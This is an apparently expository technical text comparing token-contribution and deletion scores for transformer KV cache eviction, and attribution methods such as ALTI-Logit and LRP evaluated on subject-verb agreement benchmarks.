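The contribution scores divide up a sum that the head has already computed. The deletion formula measures how far the output would move if one token's attention were redistributed to the other tokens. A value vector close to the output gives a token a higher contribution under the distance and projection scores, but it also means that deleting the token moves the output less.

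The two kinds of score can rank tokens in opposite orders. In this example, tokens A and B have the same value and C has a different one. The output is (3.6, 0.4).

| Token | Weight | Value | Norm share | Distance score | Projection share | Change in output if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | (4, 0) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.45 | (4, 0) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
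| C | 0.10 | (0, 4) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

C comes last by all three contribution scores, but dropping it moves the output furthest, because no other token supplies anything in its direction.

Conversely, a token whose value vector is zero gets zero on all three contribution scores. But if its weight is 0.9, removing it makes the other tokens' weights grow tenfold, so the output becomes ten times as long. Attention sinks come close to this case, and many eviction methods always keep the first few tokens regardless of their scores. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) uses the deletion formula and has no such rule, because sinks tend to rank high enough to stay.

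The deletion formula also gives the same result whether an analyst counts a head's value bias as part of each token's vector or as a separate term, a choice that does affect the contribution scores. Adding the same vector to every value adds it to the output too, so a − v_j stays the same.

Unlike projection shares, deletion effects don't add up. For a set J of dropped tokens with total weight P, the change is

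Σ_{i in J} p_i (a − v_i) / (1 − P)

In the example, A and B each have an effect of 0.46, but dropping both leaves only C and moves the output by 5.09. Dropping A and C moves it by only 0.57. An engineer who dropped the two tokens with the smallest individual effects would therefore pick the worst pair.

Finding the best set to drop is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Zhang and colleagues therefore score tokens one at a time. They prove that the resulting set is within a constant factor of the best one if the candidates' attention weights are small and their differences a − v_i all point to roughly the same side. The second condition can't hold for all of a head's tokens at once, since the weighted differences add up to zero, but it can hold for the tokens that get little attention. On prompts of 128,000 tokens, the second condition held in 91% of the cases they sampled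 in Llama and Mistral models and in 76% of those in a Qwen model.

They also searched exhaustively for the best half of the tokens to drop from small samples of 20 stored tokens. Where the rankings by attention and by exact change disagreed most, dropping half the tokens by exact change moved the output a median of 3% further than the best possible choice, while choosing by attention moved it 9 to 15% further.

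### Length, projection and exact change

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared several scores on RULER, a benchmark of artificial long-text tasks. The models processed a 128,000-token prompt and then kept only 5% of the cache. SnapKV ranks tokens by attention. CriticalKV chooses half of the kept tokens that way and the rest by attention times the Manhattan length of the projected value vector, which makes it a version of the norm score. AnDPro uses attention times the dot product of the value and the output, which for a single query ranks tokens exactly as signed projection shares do. DropKV, their own method, uses the exact change.

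| Method | Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Mistral-7B-512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | none | 84.8 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| SnapKV | Attention | 79.6 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| CriticalKV | Attention × length | 78.7 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| AnDPro | Attention × dot product | 79.7 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| DropKV | Exact change | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.4 |

The exact change did best in all three models, and the projection score came second. The exact change's whole lead comes from two of the eleven tasks, which both ask the model to find an item planted in a long text. On one of them, the Qwen model scored 81.6 with the exact change and 45.8 with the projection score. On the other nine tasks combined, the projection score did slightly better in every model. On LongBench, a collection of more natural tasks such as question answering and summarization, the exact change beat the strongest competitor by less than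 one point.

A planted item may have a value unlike those of the surrounding text, as C does in the example, which would favor the exact change. But the methods also differ in how they combine queries. They all score a token using the model's last eight queries, but DropKV squares each change before adding, while the older methods add their scores unsquared. A token with an attention weight of 0.8 for one query and zero for the other seven has the same total attention as a token with 0.1 for all eight, but if the weights are squared before adding, the first token's total is eight times the second's. Squaring may therefore help find a planted item even if the formula for a single query makes no difference. Testing a projection score with squared terms would separate the two explanations.

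The poor result of CriticalKV's length-based score is also hard to interpret. If the head's output a is much shorter than a token's value vector v_j, then a − v_j is almost as long as v_j, and the norm score nearly equals the exact change. CriticalKV should then do better than AnDPro, because a projection score is zero for a token whose value vector is perpendicular to the output. CriticalKV did worse, which may be due to its two-stage selection as much as its use of length.

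CriticalKV measures the length of value vectors after multiplying them by the output matrix, while DropKV measures it before. Zhang and colleagues take DropKV's better results as a sign that an eviction score doesn't need the output matrix, though they acknowledge that the two methods differ in other ways. The length after the output matrix is more relevant for explaining a model, because attention applies that matrix before adding its output to the residual stream.

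A value vector's length can still work well in practice. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (Shijo and Yoshihama, 2026) combines it with a prediction of how much attention the token will receive later. The prediction uses one learned direction for each set of keys, fit once on 192 documents. With 70% of the cache evicted, Qwen3-8B matched its full-cache average on LongBench.

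They write that attention times length measures the size of a token's direct contribution, not the exact effect of removing it. The score they use in practice also differs from that product, because it gives the logarithm of predicted attention only a tenth of the weight it gives the logarithm of length. The competing methods also predict attention differently, so the result doesn't show that length is better than direction.

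### Which queries decide what matters

A contribution score applies to one known query, while an eviction method must predict which tokens later queries will need. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this prediction matters in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*. Before evicting anything, their method has the model generate several short continuations of the prompt. It then averages each token's exact deletion effect, measured after the output matrix, over the queries from the end of the prompt and from these continuations.

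With each head's cache limited to 128 tokens, Mistral-7B scored 35.87 on LongBench when the method used only queries from the prompt. Adding queries from one continuation raised the score to 39.81, and adding queries from several continuations raised it to 40.28. Bilal and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from the queries and only a little from the deletion formula.

AnDPro reached 38.96 in the same setting without continuations. So the projection score beat the exact change when both relied on the prompt, which is the opposite of the result on RULER. When AnDPro also scored queries from continuations, the exact change did better. These methods differ in more than their formulas, but the reversal shows that a benchmark result can depend more on the choice of queries than on how the score accounts for direction.

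Go and Park found a related shift in which heads matter. As a reference, they ranked heads by how strongly each one attended to a single position while the model wrote its answer. A ranking taken at the last token of the prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with this reference, compared with 0.77 for a ranking taken at the first generated token. But in a test on code, the first generated tokens were mostly formatting, and the correlation was 0.41 until the first token with real content, where it rose to 0.77.

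PeekKV therefore waits for that first content token and measures the exact effect of each deletion there, after the output matrix. With 10% of the cache, Llama-3.1-8B kept 95.7% of its full accuracy on RULER prompts of 16,000 tokens. PeekKV also gives more memory to the heads that are active at that token, so this figure doesn't measure the deletion formula alone.

### When the lost part points elsewhere

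Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MOMENTKV*, studied how evicting tokens changes the direction of a head's output. They split the output into two attention-weighted averages, r for the kept tokens' values and e for the dropped tokens' values. If the dropped tokens had a share w of the attention, the full output is (1 − w) r + w e. After eviction the head outputs r, so the error is w (e − r).

The researchers kept 128 of 4,096 tokens in Llama-3-8B, choosing them by accumulated attention. The dropped tokens had received less than 8% of the attention on average, but removing them caused an average error of more than 20% of the output vector's length. The average value vectors of the kept and dropped tokens were nearly perpendicular in every layer, so the kept tokens couldn't make up for the dropped ones.

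The right angle explains only part of the error. If r and e were perpendicular and equally long, losing 8% of the attention would cause an error of about 12%. The rest must come from differences in length or from layers whose errors are much larger than average. Attention sinks may contribute, since their short value vectors would make r short.

Li and colleagues keep a summary of the dropped tokens: their number and sums computed from their keys and values. They score each remaining token by its attention times the length of the part of its value that the summary does not predict. This score also measures how irreplaceable a token is, but the replacement is the summary. Their method beat all the methods it was compared with on LongBench and RULER at every cache size. Better choices of tokens are only part of the reason, because the method also uses the summary to add back an estimate of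 the lost output.

### The change in the prediction

A large change in a head's output may have little effect on the next word. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, tested how well different scores predict the effect of removing tokens on the model's final probabilities. They ran Llama-3.1-8B with many different sets of stored tokens masked, one set at a time, and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities differed from those with the full cache. They then ranked the same sets by four scores that don't require a masked run.

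| Score for a set of dropped tokens | Rank correlation with the true change |
|---|---|
| Attention on the dropped tokens | 0.45 |
| Length of the change in the heads' outputs | 0.53 |
| Estimated change in the prediction, one token at a time | 0.67 |
| Estimated change in the prediction, whole set | 0.77 |

The estimates in the last two rows extend the deletion formula to the logits of every word in the vocabulary. To compute them, the method takes the change in each head's output after the output matrix, sums these changes over all heads and layers, and converts the total to logits using a linear approximation of the final normalization. Like direct logit attribution, the estimates leave out the effect of these changes on later layers.

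The biggest improvement, from 0.53 to 0.67, came from estimating the change in the prediction instead of measuring the length of the change in the heads' outputs. This was true even though the estimate treats dropped tokens one at a time and ignores their interactions, which the length measure includes. Accounting for the interactions added another 0.10. We would expect an estimate of the prediction's change to track that change best. The more useful finding is that the length of even the exact change in the heads' outputs is only a moderate guide to the change in the prediction.

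The difference also appeared in task performance when most of the cache was removed. With 90% removed, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.8 on RULER at 16,000 tokens using attention, 40.6 using a method based on changes in head outputs, and 52.5 using the prediction-based method, compared with 75.0 for the full cache. With only 10% removed, all three methods scored between 74.0 and 74.8, so mild compression is a very weak test of a scoring method.

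Hwang and colleagues didn't include the norm score or the projection share in their ranking test. Adding them would show directly which of the two better predicts the effect of eviction.

### From compression to explanation

The finding about predictions is the most useful of these results for explaining a model, because it compares several scores for the same evictions with a measured effect. It supports using logit contributions, or an actual masked run, to explain why the model predicted a word. The benchmark scores are weaker evidence because they also depend on which queries are used, how memory is divided among heads and which tokens are protected from eviction.

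Redundancy also matters differently for removing tokens than for explaining the output. Suppose a prompt gives a password twice, and an attention head reads both copies equally when the model repeats it. An engineer can safely drop one copy. But someone who tried to explain the output by dropping one copy at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though the password came from them. Measuring each copy's share by projection gives credit to both, but it can't show that one would have been enough.

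If evicting a token doesn't change the answer, that doesn't show the model never needed the token. Eviction usually happens after the model has read the prompt, when attention has already carried information from each token into the vectors of later ones. If the model has copied a name from one sentence into the vectors of the next, evicting the original name can leave the answer unchanged, even though deleting the name from the text before the model reads it could change the answer completely.

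## Tests against words known to decide the prediction

Researchers can also test a score without deleting anything, which avoids giving the model unusual inputs. In "A report about the Impressionists has", English grammar requires "has" because the subject is "report". A score that ranks words by how much they contributed to predicting "has" over "have" should rank "report" first.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, tested explanations on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. Simple rules automatically pick out the word that decides which form is correct. In "Katherine can't help herself", the deciding word is "Katherine", which "herself" refers to. In "Craig explored that grocery store", it is "that", which rules out "stores". Explanations of the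 difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect words generally found the deciding word better than explanations of one logit, which didn't always beat random scores.

### Mean reciprocal rank

The usual measure of success is the mean reciprocal rank. For each sentence, we sort the tokens from highest to lowest score, find the first token that belongs to a deciding word, and divide 1 by its rank. We then average over all sentences. If the deciding word ranks first in one sentence, second in another and fourth in a third, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58.

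A random ranking scores higher on short texts. With one deciding word, it averages 0.52 for four tokens and 0.26 for twelve. A score of 0.5 could therefore be good on a dataset of longer texts but no better than chance on one of short texts.

The measure also favors scores that use the two candidate words. Suppose that in the worked sum, c comes from the deciding word and the model chooses word 1 over word 2. The logit contribution ranks c first, for a reciprocal rank of 1. The norm score ranks it second (0.5), and the signed projection share ranks it last (0.25). These two scores rank c lower because they measure its share of the whole vector, while the test concerns only the choice between word 1 and word 2.

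### Tracing nearby and distant words

In 2023, Ferrando and colleagues used this test on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They compared ALTI-Logit, which uses distance scores to trace logit contributions back to the input, with plain Logit, which skips the tracing. The baselines were erasure (deleting one token at a time) and two gradient methods. They tested on BLiMP, the Mary-and-John task, and Wikipedia sentences with distracting nouns. The table shows mean reciprocal ranks for GPT-2 Small and the average distance in tokens from the deciding word to the prediction.

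| Test | Distance | Logit | ALTI-Logit | Erasure | Gradient length | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "these" and the next noun | 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| "those", adjective, noun | 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Pronoun gender | 3.2 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| "even" and "also" or "ever" | 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Subject and verb, BLiMP | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
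| Subject and verb, Wikipedia, nearest set | 8 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Subject and verb, Wikipedia, farthest set | 16.4 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Mary and John | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

Tracing gave worse results when the deciding word was one or two tokens away and better results when the subject was more distant. Some of the gaps were wider in GPT-2 XL, where ALTI-Logit scored 0.62 against 0.93 in the second row but 0.63 against 0.42 on the Wikipedia sentences with the most distant subjects. But its lead on BLiMP's subjects and verbs shrank from 0.15 to 0.07.

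This makes sense if the model copies a distant subject's number into the vectors of later words. Plain Logit credits those later words, while tracing returns some of the credit to the subject. When "these" directly precedes the noun, the vector at "these" supplies much of the evidence itself, and tracing takes credit away from it. Distance is not the only factor, because in the Mary-and-John task some heads copy the right name directly from where it occurs, so plain Logit can find it 14.9 tokens back without tracing.

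Ferrando and colleagues' two methods match the grammatical evidence better than the baselines on average, but not as consistently as the paper concludes. Both methods did worse than random on "even", where gradient length did best. Gradient length also did best on a test about which nouns fit a verb.

The Wikipedia results also have a labeling problem. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the earlier study had marked the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. With corrected answers, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 Small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. Their study left out plain Logit, so the BLiMP row is the best remaining evidence that tracing helps with subjects.

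Comparing Logit with ALTI-Logit isolates the effect of the tracing step, because both methods use the same logit contributions. The comparison can't show that distance scores are the best way to trace, because that would require repeating the tracing with norm scores or projection shares.

### The same vectors scored three ways

A translation experiment in the 2023 study comes closer to isolating the effect of the choice of score. When a translation model generates an English word, its cross-attention blocks add one vector for each German source word. We can score those vectors by length, by distance to the block's output, or by their contribution to the English word's logit. The reference answers came from 508 sentence pairs in which people had marked the words that translate each other.

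Ferrando and colleagues tested a six-layer German-English model and a multilingual model called M2M. The table shows the alignment error rate in each model's best layer, as a percentage. Lower is better, and the German-English figures are averages over five training runs.

| Score | German-English model | M2M |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 48.6 | 96.4 |
| Norm score | 41.4 | not tested |
| Distance to the output | 38.8 | 36.4 |
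| Logit contribution | 26.0 | 27.3 |

Replacing length with distance lowered the error by 2.6 points, and replacing distance with the logit contribution lowered it by another 12.8. Most of the gain came from measuring the effect on a specific word. The logit contribution had an advantage because it alone used the correct English word, which the researchers supplied even when the model would have predicted another. People's alignments are also only a guess at what the model relies on, since a model can choose an English word partly from the rest of the German sentence.

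### The 2025 subject-verb benchmark

Arras and colleagues started from 29,985 Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. In each sentence, one to four nouns between the subject and the verb differ from the subject in number, as "cabinet" does in "The keys to the cabinet are", so a model that copied the number of the nearest noun would often be wrong. The researchers used a grammar parser to find each verb's subject and discarded unclear cases, which left about 28,500 sentences per model. GPT-2 and Llama received only the text before the verb, while BERT received the whole sentence with the verb masked. The six models predicted the right verb form in 92 to 97% of cases, and the researchers scored the explanations only for those cases.

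The tests covered layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as well as ALTI-Logit. LRP starts with the difference between the two verb forms' logits and passes it backwards through the network. The share that reaches a neuron is called its relevance, and the neuron divides it among its inputs in proportion to what they added. If one input supplied 3, another supplied −1, and the neuron has a relevance of 10, the inputs get 15 and −5. Like ALTI-Logit, LRP freezes the attention weights and the normalization divisors. Unlike ALTI-Logit, it also passes relevance back through MLP blocks and keeps the signs in every layer.

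Arras and colleagues prove that multiplying each input vector by a gradient gives the same result, provided the gradient is computed with certain parts of the network held constant. A token's relevance is therefore the dot product of its embedding and a direction that represents the verb choice. In effect, LRP extends the signed logit contribution to the input tokens.

A variant called AttnLRP doesn't freeze the attention weights. Where the model multiplies an attention weight by a value, it gives half the relevance to each, so words that only influenced where the model attended can also get credit. The last two methods were the gradient's length, which is never negative, and the dot product of gradient and input, which has a sign. These are the mean reciprocal ranks:

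| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
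| Random | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP did best on Llama. The same methods came first when Arras and colleagues counted how often the subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens. On GPT-2 Small, this happened 87% of the time with ALTI-Logit and 71% with AttnLRP. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 69% and 88%. The researchers can't yet explain why the model families differ so much. They didn't adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, which normalizes its vectors at a different point.

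The special token that marks the start of Llama's input may cause part of the drop. In the five Llama-3.2-1B examples that Arras and colleagues display, ALTI-Logit gives high relevance to both this token and the subject. If the token ranks first in a sentence, the subject's reciprocal rank can be at most 0.5. Leaving the token out of the ranking would show how much of the drop it causes.

LRP and AttnLRP differ only in how they handle the attention calculation, so comparing them tests the assumption that attention weights are frozen. Dropping that assumption raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.53 to 0.81 on Llama-3.2-1B but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.63 on GPT-2 Small. Comparing ALTI-Logit with LRP is harder to interpret because they treat both signs and MLP blocks differently. However, ALTI-Logit beat LRP on three of the four models tested with both, which shows that a method can lose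 the signs while tracing and still rank subjects well.

### Counting only positive relevance

A ranking doesn't show how much of the total score the deciding word receives. Yin and Neubig measured this by adding up the scores of the deciding words, written as a dot product between the scores and a list of ones and zeros. Ferrando and colleagues dropped this measure because it favors scores that are always positive. Suppose a method that uses signed scores gives the deciding word 0.6 in one sentence and −0.2 in another. The average is 0.2, but taking absolute values raises it to 0.4, so the method rates higher on this measure if it drops the minus sign that shows its mistake.

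Arras and colleagues instead used relevance mass accuracy:

relevance mass accuracy = positive relevance on the subject / total positive relevance

This tends to favor signed scores. In "The keys to the cabinet are", suppose "keys" gets 3, "to" gets 1 and "cabinet" gets −2, because "cabinet" favors "is". The accuracy is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. With absolute values it would be 3 / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.50. Some of this advantage is justified, since the signed score correctly shows that "cabinet" opposed the plural. But if "keys" had received −3, the accuracy would be zero with signed scores and still 0.50 with absolute values.

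A random signed score gains nothing from the rule, because negative values remove the subject as often as they remove any other word. In the worked sum, if a is the deciding word, the accuracy is 0.24 for the norm score, 0.39 for absolute projection shares, 0.50 for signed shares and 0.80 for the distance score. The distance score benefits most because clipping has already removed b and c.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
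|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| LRP | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| AttnLRP | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Gradient length | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

By this measure, LRP does slightly better than ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, whereas ALTI-Logit does better by mean reciprocal rank. The best method puts only about 40% of its positive relevance on the subject.

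Arras and colleagues also tried a measure based only on the signs of the scores. It counts a token as correct if it belongs to the subject and has a positive score, or lies outside the subject and has a score of zero or less. Random scores get 0.50. Gradient length is always positive, so it gets every token outside the subject wrong. Its result on GPT-2 was 0.15, about the proportion of tokens that belong to the subject. LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit also did worse than random on every model, with results between 0.23 and 0.45. The researchers conclude that the measure wrongly treats every positive score outside the subject as an error, since other words can also make the right verb form more likely.

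### When the model relies on other words

Grammar determines which word should decide the prediction, but a model may use a different word as a shortcut. A score that correctly identified the shortcut would then fail the test, while one that picked the word expected from grammar would pass. Researchers distinguish plausibility, which is agreement with what people expect, from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model does.

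Some sentences offer more than one clue. In "Many people have", either "many" or "people" is enough to choose the plural. Ferrando and colleagues left out two BLiMP sets for this reason. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) studied such cases in Wikipedia biographies, where a name and several earlier pronouns can each determine whether the next pronoun is "he" or "she". One of its measures was Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023), which sets each token's value vector to zero in turn and records how much the vector at the predicted position changes direction. Amirzadeh and colleagues also replaced activations at the cue words and measured the effect on the model's confidence. By both measures, BERT relied mostly on the earliest cues and GPT-2 on the last ones.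 Norm scores gave similar results to Value Zeroing, while raw attention weights showed no clear pattern.

An answer key that accepted only the person's name would suit BERT but penalize an accurate explanation of GPT-2. A score that described both models correctly could then seem to work only on BERT.

The Wikipedia benchmark partly answers this objection. Its distracting nouns all differ in number from the subject, and Arras and colleagues keep only the sentences that the model gets right, so the model can't have copied the number of those nouns. It could still have been right by favoring plural verbs, which 67% of the sentences need. BERT could also have used words after the verb.

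Ferrando and colleagues found that the deciding words contributed less to the logit difference when GPT-2 XL chose the wrong form. This suggests that the model uses those words, but they measured the contributions with ALTI-Logit, the method under test. Amirzadeh and colleagues offer more independent support, at least for pronouns, because they replaced activations to measure the effect on the prediction without using any of the scores. They found that the cue words that contributed most to the vector at the predicted position also mattered most to the model's choice of pronoun.

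Synthetic tasks give researchers more control because they can design the data so that only one word predicts the answer. Arras and colleagues suggest complementing their benchmark with such tasks and with networks whose workings are already known. With such a network, researchers could check measured contributions against what the model computes, and not only against what grammar requires.
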